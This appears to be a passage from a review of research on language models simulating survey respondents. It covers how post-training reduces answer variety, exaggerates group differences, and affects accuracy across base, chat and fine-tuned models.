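GPT-3 was a base model and ChatGPT a post-trained one, so part of the disagreement between these early studies could come from post-training. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three matched pairs of base and post-trained models. It used 59 Pew questions about the economy, asked of the general public and of six groups such as Republicans and Protestants. The models did two tasks. In the first, they answered many times as individual people, in free text that another model sorted into the survey's categories. In the second, they stated what percentage of people would choose each answer. The table gives the average total variation distance, so lower is better.

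| Model | Answering as individuals, base | Answering as individuals, post-trained | Stating percentages, base | Stating percentages, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

When answering as individuals, the base models had lower error in all 21 comparisons, by about 38% on average. However, they beat a baseline that gives every answer equal probability, which scores 0.271, in only 11 of the 21. Measured by Wasserstein distance, they beat the baseline in 20, so their mistakes tended to fall on neighbouring answers. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) also found that its base models gave many more invalid answers than the post-trained ones and were less stable, while the post-trained models varied less than people do.

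Post-trained models were usually better at stating percentages, and Claude Opus 4.6, the only large commercial model in the comparison, did best with 0.142. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that post-trained models mostly equalled or beat their base versions on a test of knowledge about real-world distributions. Post-training seems to preserve most of a model's knowledge of how people differ but make the model worse at reproducing those differences when it writes as them.

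The distinction helps to explain a result that looks like the reverse. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 sets of human answers, from opinion polls to moral dilemmas, and tested 45 models. For real answers $P$, predicted answers $Q$ and equal probabilities $U$, the score is essentially

$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Large post-trained models generally beat their base versions, but the two kinds did different tasks. The post-trained models had to state percentages, whereas the researchers read the base models' answers from their token probabilities.

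Even so, the benefit of post-training depended on how much people disagreed. It helped by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer, but hurt once the entropy of the human answers passed about 80% of its maximum. The answers to the invented garage question have 91% of the maximum entropy, so a base model would probably do better on it.

### How post-training removes variety

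Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tracked how OLMo 2 lost variety during training. They told the model to choose among options with given probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and measured the total variation distance between its choices and the target. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after fine-tuning on examples, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning.

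Extra training alone doesn't explain this. A version of Qwen2.5 with trillions more tokens of next-token training, mainly on code, had an error of 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the original base model and 0.540 for the chat version. The researchers also added the parameter changes from post-training to the Qwen base model in varying amounts. The error rose as they added more, even beyond the full change. This is good evidence that post-training causes the higher error, at least in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The base models weren't reliable either, since they failed on both of the harder targets with five options.

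Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, give a theoretical reason. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the distribution of the text, but later training rewards individual responses. If 70% of people choose A, a model that always predicts A is right 70% of the time. A model that chooses A 70% of the time, as people do, is right only

$$0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$$

of the time. Training that rewards the best single answer therefore pushes the model away from human variety, even when the model knows exactly how people divide.

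Users can't easily undo this by making the output more random. The usual method divides the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. On some of the targets, GPT-4o's logit for its favourite option was 14 nats above the next. To get back to a 70:30 split, the temperature would have to be

$$\frac{14}{\ln(70/30)}\approx16.5$$

and OpenAI allows at most 2.

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that the Assistant character described earlier may be part of the problem, because a chatbot that answers as a Republican is the Assistant playing a Republican. They acknowledge that post-training may simply make all output less varied. One of Jang and colleagues' results favours this simpler explanation. GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, a task that doesn't require it to play a character.

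### From too little variety to stereotypes

A model can caricature groups without any extra prejudice if it loses the variety within them. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, so the distance between the two groups is 0.20. If a model always gives each group's most common answer, every simulated Democrat supports the policy, every simulated Republican opposes it, and the distance becomes 1.

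In Grief-Albert and colleagues' test, post-trained models exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size, while base models shrank them to about 70%. Base models also ranked the differences more accurately, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for post-trained models. But post-training can't be the only source of stereotypes, because GPT-2, which was only pretrained, associated African American English with laziness.

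Jang and colleagues saw the collapse on real survey questions too. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of people by race, sex, age, education, income and party. For 57 of 100 sampled pairs of a person and a question, the model gave the same answer in all 50 attempts. Using descriptions of the people who had actually answered each question didn't reduce the error.

### Sensitivity to wording

A simulated answer can change when researchers reorder or relabel the options, according to a study cited in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. People are also sensitive to wording, but not necessarily in the same ways. The loss of variety makes the problem worse, because when a model gives nearly all its probability to one answer, a change of wording that switches its preferred answer can change the answers of nearly every simulated respondent.

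Jang and colleagues used this weakness to cut GPT-4o's average error from 0.46 to 0.36, by randomly varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the person's description. The gaps between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones, so the added variety wasn't just noise. Changing only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect on how much the answers varied. The researchers don't know why the order of the options affects the model's answers so much. When only the overall distribution of answers is needed, asking GPT-4o for it directly worked much better, with an error of 0.22.

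Commercial models can also change without notice. In the 2024 critique, the same prompt gave a different distribution of answers in July 2023 than in April.

### People who write little online

Santurkar and colleagues found that all nine models were poor matches for people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. They suggest that OpenAI's post-trained models matched poorly because almost none of the people who rated responses for their training were over 65. That can't be the whole explanation, because the base models, which were trained without such ratings, also matched these groups badly.

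Another possible explanation is that the corpus contains little text by these people, and other results are compatible with that. GPT-3 matched the votes of 90% to 93% of Americans with a high interest in politics but only 74% to 81% of those with a low interest, who presumably write less about it. But their votes may also be harder to predict from a short description. In SimBench, models lost 9.9 points when asked to simulate people with a given level of religious practice instead of the general public, compared with 1.2 points for men or women. But religious practice may also matter more to the answers than sex does, especially as Hu and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which groups differed. Testing the explanation would require comparing a model's error for each group with the amount of text that group contributed to its corpus. Neither Santurkar's team nor Hu's did this, so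 scarcity is a plausible cause but has no direct support.

### Training on people's answers

Another approach is to train the model further on records of what people chose. Binz and colleagues did this in 2025 with Centaur, a set of Llama models fine-tuned on Psych-101, a large collection of psychology experiments. They wanted Centaur to predict human choices in experiments generally, including ones it was not trained on.

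Hu and colleagues used SimBench to test how far this carries over to other tasks. Centaur improved on the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and kept more of its variety, doing relatively well where people disagreed. But it scored only 8.5, which means it closed less than a tenth of the gap between giving every answer equal probability and matching people's real answers. The ordinary chat version scored 16.6 and did better where people agreed. This counts against treating Centaur as a general model of human behaviour, although it doesn't show how well Centaur predicts experiments like those in Psych-101. Even accurate predictions wouldn't show how people think, since a model can learn which gamble most people take without weighing the risks as they do.

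Fine-tuning may work better when the new questions resemble the old ones. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) is a stringent test because the predictions and criteria were recorded before real people answered its 22 questions. Without fine-tuning, the model's ranking of the questions by average answer had a correlation of 0.71 with the real ranking, and 14 of its 22 predicted averages were within a tenth of the scale of the real ones. But its simulated respondents agreed with one another more than people did, and it couldn't reliably rank the questions by how much people would disagree. Fine-tuning on an earlier round of the survey corrected the ranking by disagreement, but the model still underestimated how much people disagreed.

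Simulated respondents can be useful even when their answers vary too little. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites a study in which they predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. But once researchers have real answers to train on, they can also use ordinary statistics instead of a language model. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a comparison in which a standard statistical model of how answers vary together did as well as the best simulated respondents.
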